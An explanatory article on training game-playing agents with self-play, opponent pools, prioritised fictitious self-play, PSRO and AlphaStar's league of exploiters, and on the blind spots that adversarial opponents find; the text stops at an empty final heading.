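# Training game-playing and language agents against opponents that seek their weaknesses: self-play, leagues, exploiters and the blind spots that remain

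## What self-play trains and what it leaves untested

Self-play trains a program for a competitive game by having it play against itself. The program begins with random moves and shifts towards the moves that won, so its opponent improves at the same pace. Programs trained this way play chess, shogi and Go better than any human, but some repeatedly lose to opponents that an amateur can beat. Researchers have responded by training agents against opponents built to look for weaknesses, and by attacking finished agents to see which weaknesses remain.

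This research aims to train a policy (the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent chooses its actions) that no opponent can beat easily. Checking that a policy wins on average is easier, because the developer can pick some opponents, play a few thousand games and count the wins. But the developer learns little from this about how the policy would do against other opponents, especially one built specifically to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes average-case from worst-case performance, and reports that superhuman Go programs can perform well on average and still perform badly in the worst case.

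### Rewards, opponents and curricula

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a situation, acts and receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the total reward. A second learner complicates this because each agent is part of the other's environment, so both environments keep changing, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*. Most work on self-play concerns two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

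A curriculum is the sequence of tasks on which an agent trains. In a two-player game the rules stay fixed and most of the difficulty comes from the opponent, so choosing the opponents means choosing the curriculum. The simplest choice is self-play, in which the learner plays against its own current policy. This usually works better than training against a fixed opponent, because an opponent of equal strength keeps the outcome uncertain. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that once a learner is far stronger than its opponent, it wins nearly every game whatever it changes, and the results no longer show which changes help.

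### AlphaZero, search and visits

The best-known self-play program is AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. It combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move (the policy output) and an estimate of the final result (the value output). The search looks ahead by running simulations. Each simulation follows moves through the tree of continuations explored so far until it reaches a new position, then adds the network's value estimate for that position to the running averages of the moves that led there.

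At every branch the search takes the move with the highest score, in the form given by Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, P(a) is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to all moves at that branch, n(a) is the number of visits to a itself, and c is a constant. The second term steers the search towards moves that the network favours but the search has rarely tried. When the search ends, the program plays the most visited move or, during training, picks a move at random with probability proportional to its visits. Search effort is therefore usually measured in visits per move.

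The formula can leave an unlikely move untried for thousands of visits. Suppose c is 1 and the leading move has an average value of 0.6. A move with a network probability of 0.005 and no visits starts with Q = 0, and after 800 visits to its rivals its score is only 0.14. The search will not try it until the total number of visits passes 14,000. If that move refutes the plan, a short search misses it. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the move probabilities, but only at the root of the tree, so neglected moves there are occasionally tried.

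In the training loop, the program plays both sides of a game, running 800 search simulations per move in the original work. Gradient descent then moves the network's value estimates towards the actual result and its move probabilities towards the search's visit counts. Search usually improves on the network's first guess, so the network learns from a somewhat stronger player than itself, and the better network makes the next search stronger. In chess, Silver and colleagues ran this loop for nine hours and 44 million games on some 5,000 specialised processors. The resulting program lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess engine. KataGo, the open-source Go program that Wang and colleagues attacked, follows the same recipe with many refinements.

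AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, generated its training games with the best player so far, and a new network had to win 55% of an evaluation match to replace that player. AlphaZero drops this test and always plays with the latest parameters, so it never trains against older versions of itself.

### Measuring how far a policy can be beaten

A best response to a policy is the policy that scores highest against it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only its own; each is a best response to the others. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give a player the same average score, the value of the game, and an equilibrium policy secures at least that value against any opponent whatever. Exploitability measures how far a given policy π falls short of this guarantee:

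exploitability(π) = u(BR(π), π) − v*

Here u(BR(π), π) is the average score of a best response against π, and v* is the value of the game for the player using that best response. Researchers who assess a set of policies usually average the gain over the players, as *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does, so figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same convention.

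For example, rock-paper-scissors is symmetric, so its value is 0. If a policy plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, an opponent that always plays paper wins 50% of games and loses 20%, for an average score of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per game. Always playing rock would average −0.1, and always playing scissors −0.2, so paper is the best response and the policy's exploitability is 0.3. A policy that plays each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero.

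That perfectly safe policy also only breaks even on average, even against an opponent that always plays rock. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) reports the same effect in Leduc poker, a six-card version of the game. Against a badly flawed agent, a near-equilibrium policy won about 30% of what a best response could have won. A player that is hard to exploit is not necessarily good at exploiting others.

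### Running in circles

Pure self-play never reaches the safe policy in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the first version always plays rock. The best response is to always play paper, so the second version does that. The third always plays scissors, and the fourth returns to rock. Each version beats its predecessor in every game, which would look good on a training chart, but has an exploitability of 1, the maximum.

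The cause is non-transitivity, as in rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play relies on an agent that beats the latest version also beating all the earlier ones. This holds in a purely transitive game, where a single rating per player determines who wins. They proved that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive and a cyclic part. An agent that beats its previous version may therefore have improved in the transitive part or only moved another step round the cycle, and its win rate does not show which.

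Smaller steps do not solve the problem. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) ran a standard gradual learning rule against itself, starting close to the safe mixture. After 2,000 steps, a common measure of distance from equilibrium grew from 0.036 to 1.2, and one player's probability of rock fell from 0.40 to 0.14. The win rate against the current opponent stays flat throughout because both policies rotate together. *GARIP* (2026) reports the same outward spiral for plain gradient updates.

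Cycles occur in complex games as well as children's games. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies. Players can use early moves as signals while either side can still win. Each strategy can identify its opponent from these signals and then win or lose according to a prearranged list, so any pattern of wins and losses is possible, including a cycle. These strategies are artificial and weak. Czarnecki and colleagues expect cycles to shrink as skill rises towards the top, and data from nine games fitted that expectation. But a program near the top can still belong to a cycle that passes through much weaker players, as when superhuman Go programs lose to opponents weaker than amateurs.

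### Why self-play is said to be safe, and where the argument breaks

In theory, self-play can produce unexploitable policies. If self-play between rational learners settles, it must settle at a Nash equilibrium, because anywhere else one of the learners could still gain by changing its policy. In fictitious play, a version of self-play that dates from 1951, each player responds to the average of its opponent's past play instead of to the opponent's latest policy. In two-player zero-sum games, these averages provably converge to equilibrium.

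Only the average of a player's choices converges to the equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. After 20,000 rounds of fictitious play, each player's overall frequency of heads is 0.5025, almost exactly the equilibrium value of 0.5. But in any single round the player still picks either heads or tails with certainty, so an opponent who knows the choice wins every time. A developer who saves the last checkpoint and discards the history therefore keeps an exploitable strategy and loses the average.

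Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, applied the idea to neural networks. One network learns a best response to the other players' past behaviour, and a second imitates the agent's own past best responses, so it plays their average. In Leduc poker, this method approached equilibrium where common reinforcement learning methods diverged. It also diverged when the second network learned only from a sliding window of recent play.

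AlphaZero has no such averaging network. This does less damage in chess and Go than it would in poker, because both players see everything and some unexploitable policy exists that never needs to randomise. A single final network could in principle represent that policy. Poker players have to randomise, and Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) state in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* that AlphaZero-style search cannot minimise exploitability there. Newer methods try to make the final policy itself converge. The one in *GARIP* ties the learner to a running average of its past and comes close to equilibrium on small matrix games, though such results are easiest to obtain in small games.

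The theory also assumes that each player can compute a best response. An exact computation must search the entire game tree, which Timbers and colleagues call barely feasible for a simple form of two-player poker with about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points and out of the question for Go, with roughly 10<sup>170</sup>. Some versions of the theorem allow approximate responses if the error is bounded, but nobody has such a bound for a large network after a finite number of training steps. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that a suitably regularised learner reaches an approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of states, but Go has far too many states for even one step per state. In practice, a winning reply that the learner never discovers has no effect on how its policy is trained.

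For Go, the most important condition is coverage of positions. In theory, fictitious play corrects the policy at every position, but a network learns only from the positions that its training games and searches reach, and must generalise to the rest. Standard AlphaZero starts every game from the same opening position, and both sides then favour moves that the current network rates highly. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a chess position that the network rated as good for White although it favoured Black. The usual search missed this position, so it never entered the training games that might have corrected the error.

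Grupen and colleagues trained an AlphaZero agent on tic-tac-toe, a game small enough that every position can be checked. The agent played optimally, but its value estimates were wrong in many legal positions, sometimes predicting a near-certain loss where a win was available. These errors, which search concealed during play, were largest in positions that training had rarely or never reached.

If self-play is limited by the range of positions it covers, starting games from different positions should help when more of the same training does not. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, using a nearly converged network for 9×9 Go. They restarted games from positions where the network's evaluation had differed most from the eventual result, and the network's win rate against KataGo rose from 69.3% to 78.2%. Further training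 from the empty board brought no improvement, and neither did restarting from randomly chosen past positions. KataGo also varies its starting positions in training, so variety alone does not guarantee adequate coverage.

In games that have been solved exactly, we can measure how many errors self-play leaves uncorrected. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, compared an AlphaZero-style agent with a perfect Connect Four solver. The agent chose a best move on 78.5% of turns in its own self-play games, but in only 33 of 56 positions (59%) reached by random moves. The sample is small, and since the solver also prefers quicker wins, some of the mismatches may be slower wins rather than blunders. One would expect this drop if the agent had learned the positions that arise in its own play better than the rest of the game.

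### Blind spots and ordinary weakness

A blind spot is a kind of situation that a policy misjudges badly and that its training opponents did not force it to learn. Ordinary weakness is a general lack of skill, which loses games to any competent opponent, lowers the policy's rating, and tends to shrink with more training or search. A policy with a blind spot can otherwise play superbly and go millions of games without losing because of it, until an opponent deliberately steers the game towards it.

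Exploitability does not distinguish a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play from a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, as Timbers and colleagues point out. They propose also considering how much training an opponent needs to find a winning line. Wang and colleagues add a test based on non-transitivity. If an exploiting policy beats a program but loses to an amateur whom the program beats, the policy won through a specific flaw in the program, since it does not play well in general.

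Timbers and colleagues found such a flaw in a Go agent they had trained as a replica of AlphaZero. Their exploiting program kept playing until the board was almost full, then both sides passed and the computer scoring rules gave it the game. Human players remove dead stones before counting, and under that custom the replica would have won, so its mistake was more about the scoring than the fighting. Until the end, the replica's network confidently predicted a win. Timbers and colleagues suspect that it had seen such boards only at the very start of training, when play was still close to random, and had since forgotten how to evaluate them. The network also gave passing a very low probability, so the search hardly examined that move until the end. In one instance a longer search lowered the estimate, but by then passing had accumulated so many visits that the replica chose it anyway.

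## Choosing opponents from an agent's own past

A learner that trains only against its current self can cycle through the same strategies because it no longer faces the ones it has abandoned. The usual remedy is to periodically save a frozen copy of the policy, which can still play but no longer learns. These copies form the opponent pool, and before each training game a sampling rule determines whether the learner plays its current self or a copy from the pool.

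The rule for choosing past opponents matters even in simple contests. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), two simulated robots, a four-legged "ant" and a two-legged humanoid, learned sumo wrestling against copies of themselves. These copies came from the whole training history, from the most recent half or fifth of it, or from the latest version alone. Training against only the latest version produced the worst wrestlers. The whole history worked best for the ant and the most recent half for the humanoid. This is probably because an early ant that moves at random is still an obstacle in a small ring, while an early humanoid cannot stand and loses almost immediately.

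### The latest copy or the whole history

Pure self-play needs no storage and always supplies an opponent of the learner's own strength, but the policy can overfit to that one opponent. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in a game of laser tag. They trained pairs of agents together in runs that differed only in random seed, then paired agents from different runs. The pairs' combined score fell by 34% on a small map and 72% on a larger one. When the agents had instead trained against mixtures of earlier policies, the drops were 5.5% and 15%.

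Fictitious self-play draws opponents uniformly from the whole pool, so the learner faces the average of past play that fictitious play calls for. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), in *DiffFP*, who apply the idea to simulated racing, write the update of that average as

π<sub>k+1</sub> = k/(k+1) · π<sub>k</sub> + 1/(k+1) · BR

Here π<sub>k</sub> is the player's average policy after k rounds and BR is its best response to the opponent's average. The tenth response gets a weight of one tenth, and the weights of the earlier nine shrink so that all ten are equal.

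Giving every past copy equal weight wastes games. With 100 copies in the pool, the latest one gets 1% of the games, and the learner already beats many of the others almost every time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, ran into this problem with AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for StarCraft II, a video game in which two players build economies and armies in real time and each sees only part of the map.

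### Prioritised fictitious self-play

AlphaStar's answer was prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), which draws past opponents with probabilities that depend on how often the learner beats them. If x(B) is the learner's win rate against opponent B, the probability of drawing B is

P(B) = f(x(B)) / Σ<sub>C</sub> f(x(C))

where the sum runs over all candidates C in the pool and f is a weighting function. Vinyals and colleagues use two:

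f<sub>hard</sub>(x) = (1 − x)<sup>p</sup>

f<sub>var</sub>(x) = x(1 − x)

With f<sub>hard</sub>, most games are against the opponents that beat the learner most often, even more so when p is larger, while with f<sub>var</sub>, most are against opponents about as strong as the learner. For a pool of three opponents, the shares of training games are as follows.

| Learner's win rate | Uniform | f<sub>hard</sub>, p = 2 | f<sub>var</sub> |
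|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 76% | 21% |

For f<sub>hard</sub>, the raw weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, and dividing each by their sum of 1.07 gives the percentages. An opponent that the learner always beats gets zero weight and drops out until the learner starts losing to it again. This requires current win rates, and AlphaStar's training kept re-estimating them for the whole pool.

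Vinyals and colleagues describe f<sub>hard</sub> as a smooth approximation of worst-case optimisation, whereas uniform sampling optimises the average. Ignoring draws, the learner's loss rate against an opponent is 1 − x. If the learner meets opponents in proportion to (1 − x)<sup>p</sup> and takes a small gradient step to win more often against each, its average step reduces the sum of (1 − x)<sup>p+1</sup> over the pool, because the derivative of (1 − x)<sup>p+1</sup> contains the factor (1 − x)<sup>p</sup>. At p = 0, sampling is uniform and the sum is the total loss rate. As p grows, the largest term dominates the sum, so reducing it increasingly means improving against the hardest opponent.

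A policy that wins 95%, 95% and 20% of its games against three opponents has a higher average win rate than one that wins 65% against each (70% versus 65%). With p = 2, however, the first policy's cubed loss rates sum to 0.51 and the second's to 0.13, so f<sub>hard</sub> favours the second, which has no glaring weakness.

The difference is largest when strategies that beat the learner are rare in the pool. Suppose the pool holds 900 players, about as many as AlphaStar's training produced, and the learner beats 899 of them 90% of the time but always loses to the last. Uniform sampling gives that opponent one game in 900, so the learner can keep losing to it with almost no effect on its average win rate. Under f<sub>hard</sub> with p = 2, that opponent gets one game in ten.

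But a learner that loses every game gets as little information as one that wins every game, so f<sub>hard</sub> can waste games on opponents far too strong for the learner. AlphaStar therefore switched to f<sub>var</sub> for agents that were struggling. On its own, f<sub>var</sub> would be a poor safeguard, because it gives no weight to an opponent the learner never beats.

In some recent experiments, language models also improved more against opponents they had some chance of beating, though the effects were modest. In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026), language models competed with one another on mathematics problems. Training against gradually harder opponents gave a final score of 0.878, compared with 0.861 for concentrating on the hardest opponents and 0.857 for training alone. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026), a language model revised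 game-playing policies after test matches. In all three games, it did better when it picked its own opponents than when it faced random ones or only the top four.

### Strength and forgetting

In practice developers mix the rules. OpenAI Five, a system for the team video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its latest parameters and 20% against past versions. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the past versions were meant to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to play against other opponents because it needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its immediate predecessor. Each past version had a quality score that fell when the current agent beat it, so easy opponents gradually came up less often. AlphaStar's main agents, the ones meant for use after training, played 35% of their games in self-play and 50% using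 PFSP against the whole pool. Most of the remaining 15% were against opponents the agent struggled with, including old versions it could no longer beat.

Vinyals and colleagues compared the sampling rules in a reduced setting, with one map, one of the game's three races on both sides, and only main agents in training. They rated the agents against a fixed set of test agents using Elo, where a higher rating means more expected wins. An even mixture of PFSP and self-play reached 1,540, pure self-play 1,519, PFSP alone 1,273 and uniform sampling 1,143. They measured forgetting by the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

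Pure self-play was clearly the worst by that measure. Its minimum win rate averaged 46%, so at a typical point in training some earlier version of the agent could beat it more often than not. The other three methods scored between 69% and 71%. Uniform sampling protected against forgetting about as well as PFSP did, but its agent was 130 points weaker than PFSP's, which fits the complaint about wasted games. Adding self-play to PFSP brought back the fast learning without the forgetting. The problem with pure self-play would have been hard to notice from the ratings alone, because it was only 21 points behind the mixture.

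### Policy-space response oracles

PFSP sets its weights from the learner's own win rates. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the method that Lanctot and colleagues introduced, also takes into account how the policies in the pool do against one another. An "oracle" here is any procedure that returns a best response. PSRO repeats four steps:

1. Play the policies in the pool against each other and enter the average results in a payoff matrix.
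2. Treat the matrix as a small game in which each player's only decision is which policy to use, and compute a meta-strategy, meaning a probability for each policy. The usual choice is a Nash equilibrium of this small game.
3. Train a new policy as an approximate best response to opponents drawn from the meta-strategy.
4. Add the new policy to the pool and return to step 1.

Suppose we play rock-paper-scissors and the pool so far holds "always rock" and "always paper". The payoff matrix, from the row player's side, is:

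| | Rock | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 |

In this small game, paper beats rock, so the equilibrium meta-strategy puts all its weight on paper. The best response to paper in the full game is scissors, which PSRO adds. Scissors beats paper and loses to rock, so the new equilibrium plays each move one third of the time. No response gains against that mixture, so the process stops. The exploitability of the meta-strategy falls from 1, the maximum, to 0 in one round.

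Uniform weights would have taken longer to add scissors. Against an even mixture of rock and paper, paper averages 0.5 and scissors 0, so fictitious self-play adds a second copy of paper. Scissors becomes an equally good reply only after that. Lanctot and colleagues show that several older methods are the same loop with other meta-strategies. Equal weights give fictitious play, and putting all the weight on the newest frozen policy gives the endless sequence of rock, paper and scissors.

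In large games, every step of PSRO is an approximation. A linear program can find the equilibrium of the payoff matrix, and *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) uses one for pools of heuristics written by language models. Finding a best response is harder. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) notes that outside small discrete games, PSRO has to use a learned approximation. Karthikeyan and Pant point out that with a limited budget, this fills the pool with under-trained policies.

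An imperfect response can also misdirect later rounds. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) gives an example in rock-paper-scissors where one player's imperfect response to rock leads the other to play an even mixture of rock and paper. The best response to that mixture is paper, but the first player's pool already contains policies that beat rock and paper, so adding paper brings it no closer to equilibrium.

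PSRO can also take a lot of computing time. In rock-paper-scissors it has to collect every strategy before it reaches the equilibrium, and the same may be true of some larger games. With K policies for each of n players, the payoff matrix has K<sup>n</sup> entries to estimate. Each new response may also need training from scratch. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, avoided this in simulated 11-a-side football by starting each response from the previous one. This saved a great deal of time, but the policies tended to play in similar styles, so the researchers varied the rewards to make the styles differ.

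Using an equilibrium as the meta-strategy can leave blind spots, because policies with zero weight in the equilibrium never appear as opponents and the new response gets no practice in the parts of the game that only they lead to. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy in the pool a minimum probability. PFSP with f<sub>hard</sub> instead keeps giving a substantial share of the games to any opponent that still beats the learner, whether or not it belongs to an equilibrium. As Song and colleagues put it, the learner has to beat everyone in the population. Neither method is better in every respect. In Leduc poker, PSRO improved faster at first, but the neural version of fictitious self-play eventually became less exploitable.

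### How large the pool must be

Balduzzi and colleagues argue that asking how good a single agent is makes no sense in a purely cyclic game, because its losses to some opponents always offset its wins against others. They instead compare whole pools of agents by the expected result when each pool plays its best mixture against the other. They tested this on Colonel Blotto, where two players secretly divide 10 coins among three areas and the higher bid takes each area. The final agent from self-play did worse than pools built with uniform or equilibrium weights, but the pool of all agents from self-play, including earlier versions, did slightly better than both. At least in this game, much of the benefit came from keeping the earlier versions.

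The best results came from training each agent only against the opponents that it already beats or ties. Balduzzi and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to explain why training against opponents that beat the agent reduces the pool's variety. Training rock against paper pushes rock towards scissors, and training paper against scissors pushes paper towards rock, so all the policies drift towards the middle. f<sub>hard</sub> seeks out the opponents that beat the learner, but it serves a different purpose. The middle is the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, so moving towards it helps a single agent that should be hard to beat but harms a pool that should contain many distinct strategies.

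The number of strategies a pool needs depends on the shape of the game. Czarnecki and colleagues expect cycles to shrink among stronger players, which would give a game the shape of a spinning top. The top's height is skill, and its width is the number of strategies that beat each other in cycles. They derive a pool size from an idealised version in which strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer.

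Suppose the learner keeps a pool of fixed size and accepts a new policy only if it beats every member. The new policy cannot come from a layer below the strongest member, since it would lose to that member. It can come from the same layer, but the next candidate then has to beat it too. Once the pool holds the whole layer, no strategy from that layer can beat every member, so the next policy must come from a higher one. If the layer consists of rock, paper and scissors, a pool of one accepts them in turn forever, whereas a pool that holds all three accepts none of them again. A pool as large as the largest layer the learner has yet to pass therefore guarantees progress.

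If layers narrow as skill increases, an agent that starts out strong can train against a smaller pool of opponents. Search, or first training the policy to imitate good human players, starts the agent at a higher skill level, where there are fewer styles to cover. This is one explanation for why AlphaZero could do without a pool and AlphaStar used a large one.

Czarnecki and colleagues tested the claim with about 1,000 agents per game, mostly standard search programs set to different depths. A simple learner started with a pool of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the pool's oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the pool on average. With a small pool, the learner cycled in all the real games, but with a pool above a critical size it almost always reached the strongest agents. In an artificial game that is cyclic throughout, no pool size was enough.

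A developer cannot use this result to choose a pool size. Finding the width of the layers would require searching the whole game tree, and anyone who could do that could solve the game directly. The evidence for narrowing is also limited. The Go data came from boards of 3×3 and 4×4 points. The StarCraft data came from AlphaStar's training, in which later agents had practised beating earlier ones, so the lower part of the shape partly reflects the training method. The defeats of superhuman programs on the full-size Go board are also evidence against the hypothesis.

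### Strategies missing from the pool

All these sampling rules choose opponents from policies that already exist, so no weighting can give the agent practice against a strategy that no past version discovered. Reinforcement learning can in principle find any new response that the game allows, but it mostly finds those it can reach through a series of small improvements. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them badly, it loses more often and goes back to ground units, and random experimentation is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps that a good air attack requires. Its frozen copies also fight on the ground, so it can't learn to defend against aircraft by playing them.

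AlphaStar relied on human games to fill such gaps. It began by imitating 971,000 recorded games, and later training rewarded it for following strategies sampled from them. In the same reduced setting as the sampling comparison, an agent trained without any human data reached an Elo of only 149, compared with 1,540 for the full method and 418 for the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. But human games add only strategies that people already play, and many games have no archive of human play.

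Results within the pool also don't show whether a strategy is missing from it. Balduzzi and colleagues observe that a population containing only rock and paper looks transitive, with paper the better strategy, until someone adds scissors. AlphaStar's training produced a similar pattern on a large scale. Among all the players from that training, Vinyals and colleagues counted the cycles of three in which each agent beat the next at least 70% of the time. Only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents and their frozen copies, while about 3 million included at least one exploiter, an agent trained only to beat particular other agents. Exploiters outnumbered main agents in the training population, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference.

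## Training agents whose job is to beat the main agent

DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league, a population of learning agents and frozen copies of them, to find strategies that were missing from its opponent pool. Besides the main agents, the league contained exploiters, which only had to beat particular agents, not play well in general.

### The exhibition version

An earlier version of the league produced the agents that played two professionals in December 2018. According to a timeline in AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 on 12 December. A week later, after more training, it beat the higher-ranked Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz by the same score. The agents played only Protoss, one of the game's three races, on a single map, and TLO normally plays a different race. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that they trained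 for 14 days in a league where each agent had its own objective, such as beating one rival, or beating many rivals while building more of a certain unit. DeepMind then drew agents for the matches from the league's Nash equilibrium and used each one only once, which made it harder for the professionals to learn an opponent's habits.

MaNa won an eleventh game, which DeepMind broadcast live on 24 January 2019. The earlier agents had received data on every visible unit on the map, while the new one had to move a camera as human players do. A report on the fan site TeamLiquid, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), says that the agent massed a single type of unit, the Stalker, and that MaNa won through careful scouting and a strong army of Immortals. DeepMind had trained this prototype for only seven days, so we can't tell from one game whether it lost because of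 the camera, the short training or its strategy. Its rating on DeepMind's internal scale, which was over 7,000 and well above MaNa's, did not predict the loss.

DeepMind presented the final version in a second post that October. *AlphaStar: Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) explains that even fictitious self-play had failed to produce strong agents. Reinforcement learning concentrates on the strategies that are easiest to improve, and the others look worse and worse as the agent stops practising them. A human player can avoid this by asking a friend to play one awkward strategy repeatedly, even if it would lose to most other people. Exploiters do the same for the main agents.

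### The three roles

The final league had 12 learning agents. Each of the three races had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, all starting from networks trained to imitate human games. Vinyals and colleagues describe the three roles as differing only in which opponents an agent plays, when a frozen copy of it joins the league, and how often it is reset to the imitation network.

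| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponents** | 35% self-play, 50% PFSP against all frozen players, 15% PFSP against forgotten opponents and past main exploiters | Current main agents, or their past copies if those are too strong | PFSP against all frozen players |
| **Copy joins the league** | Every 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> steps | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 × 10<sup>9</sup> steps | On beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> steps |
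| **Reset to the imitation network** | Never | After every copy | With 25% probability after each copy |

A central coordinator runs the league by repeating four steps:

1. Keep a table of estimated win rates for each learning agent against every player in the league. Separate machines play extra games to keep these estimates current.
2. When a learning agent needs a game, draw an opponent by the rule for its role.
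3. Update the learning agent's policy from the games it plays. Frozen opponents do not change.
4. When the agent meets the condition for its role, add a frozen copy to the league and, if the agent is an exploiter, apply the reset rule.

Each agent processed about 50,000 steps per second, so 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> steps took about 11 hours and 4 × 10<sup>9</sup> steps took about 22 hours. At that speed, the time limits alone would produce roughly 1,000 frozen players over the 44 days of training, close to the almost 900 the league created.

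If a main agent has no forgotten opponents (past main agents it can no longer beat) and no strong past exploiters to play, the 15% of games meant for them goes to self-play, which then makes up half of all its games.

A main exploiter is trained to beat the current main agents, but it would learn little by losing to them every time. If its chance of winning is below 20%, it plays half its games against past copies of the main agents, with the weighting f<sub>var</sub> making those near its own level more likely opponents. DI-engine, an open-source implementation of league training, uses the same default limits for this role, which are 70% wins against all three main agents or 4 × 10<sup>9</sup> steps.

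League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat, including past versions of the main agents and the other exploiters. A main exploiter, though, can succeed with a trick that works only on the current main agents.

### Why exploiters start over

Suppose the main agents rarely scout, and a main exploiter learns to beat them with an early attack from a hidden building. A frozen copy of the exploiter joins the league. Because this copy beats the main agents, PFSP often picks it as their opponent until they learn to defend. The next main exploiter can no longer win with the same attack and has to find another weakness.

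If the exploiter kept its parameters, it would begin the next round as a specialist in hidden buildings and would probably refine that attack instead of trying something unrelated. The reset returns it to a network that can play many human strategies. Vinyals and colleagues reset exploiters to encourage this diversity, and found that the exploiters changed their mix of army units much faster than the main agents did. A league exploiter keeps its parameters three times out of four when it is copied, so it trains for nearly two days on average before it starts over.

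The attack from a hidden building would fail against anyone who scouted in time. This does not matter for the league, because the exploiter has done its job once the main agents can defend against it. The exploiters' strategies can remain fragile because no agent in the league trains specifically to expose their weaknesses.

### What human games contribute

The resets work only if the imitation network is a good starting point. DeepMind trained it on recorded games from players in the top 22%, then refined it on 16,000 games won by very highly rated players. The refinement raised the Protoss network's win rate against the game's built-in "elite" opponent from 87% to 96%.

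The main agents later earned rewards for following human strategies. Each strategy summarized a recorded game by listing the player's first 20 units and buildings and everything that appeared during the game. Training also penalized every agent in the league, including the exploiters, when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network.

Vinyals and colleagues made such comparisons in a reduced setting. Starting from the imitation network raised the agent's Elo from 149 to 1,020, only slightly more than the 936 the network scored without any reinforcement learning. Adding the penalty gave 1,400, and adding the strategy summaries gave 1,540. Human play therefore helped throughout training as well as at the start.

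The penalty probably also narrows the search for weaknesses. It is larger for strategies that no human uses, so an exploiter is less likely to develop them. This suits an agent that will play against people, but it may leave weaknesses that only an opponent with a less human style would find.

### Scale and results against people

Each of the 12 agents used 32 of Google's third-generation TPUs, processors specialised for neural networks, and played 16,000 games at a time. Nine of the 12 were exploiters, so three quarters of this hardware trained agents that DeepMind never planned to use on their own.

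DeepMind tested the main agents on Battle.net, the game's official online matchmaking system. The agents saw the game through a camera and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds, and a professional player had approved these conditions. In the final test they won 61 of 90 games, with 25 wins in 30 games as Protoss and 18 in 30 each as Terran and Zerg. All three reached Grandmaster, the highest level, and their ratings put AlphaStar above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players on the European server. The imitation networks had ranked above 84% of players.

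The opponents in these games did not know that they were playing AlphaStar. DeepMind had cut short an earlier test when players identified the agent after 50 games, and it spread the final games over several anonymous accounts. Vinyals and colleagues chose these conditions to estimate the agent's strength, and state that the conditions do not directly measure how easily opponents could exploit it over repeated games. A human who plays the same agent many times can try different strategies, notice which ones work and repeat them. In DeepMind's October post, MaNa said the restricted version was compelling to play, but that as a professional he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

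### How much the exploiters helped

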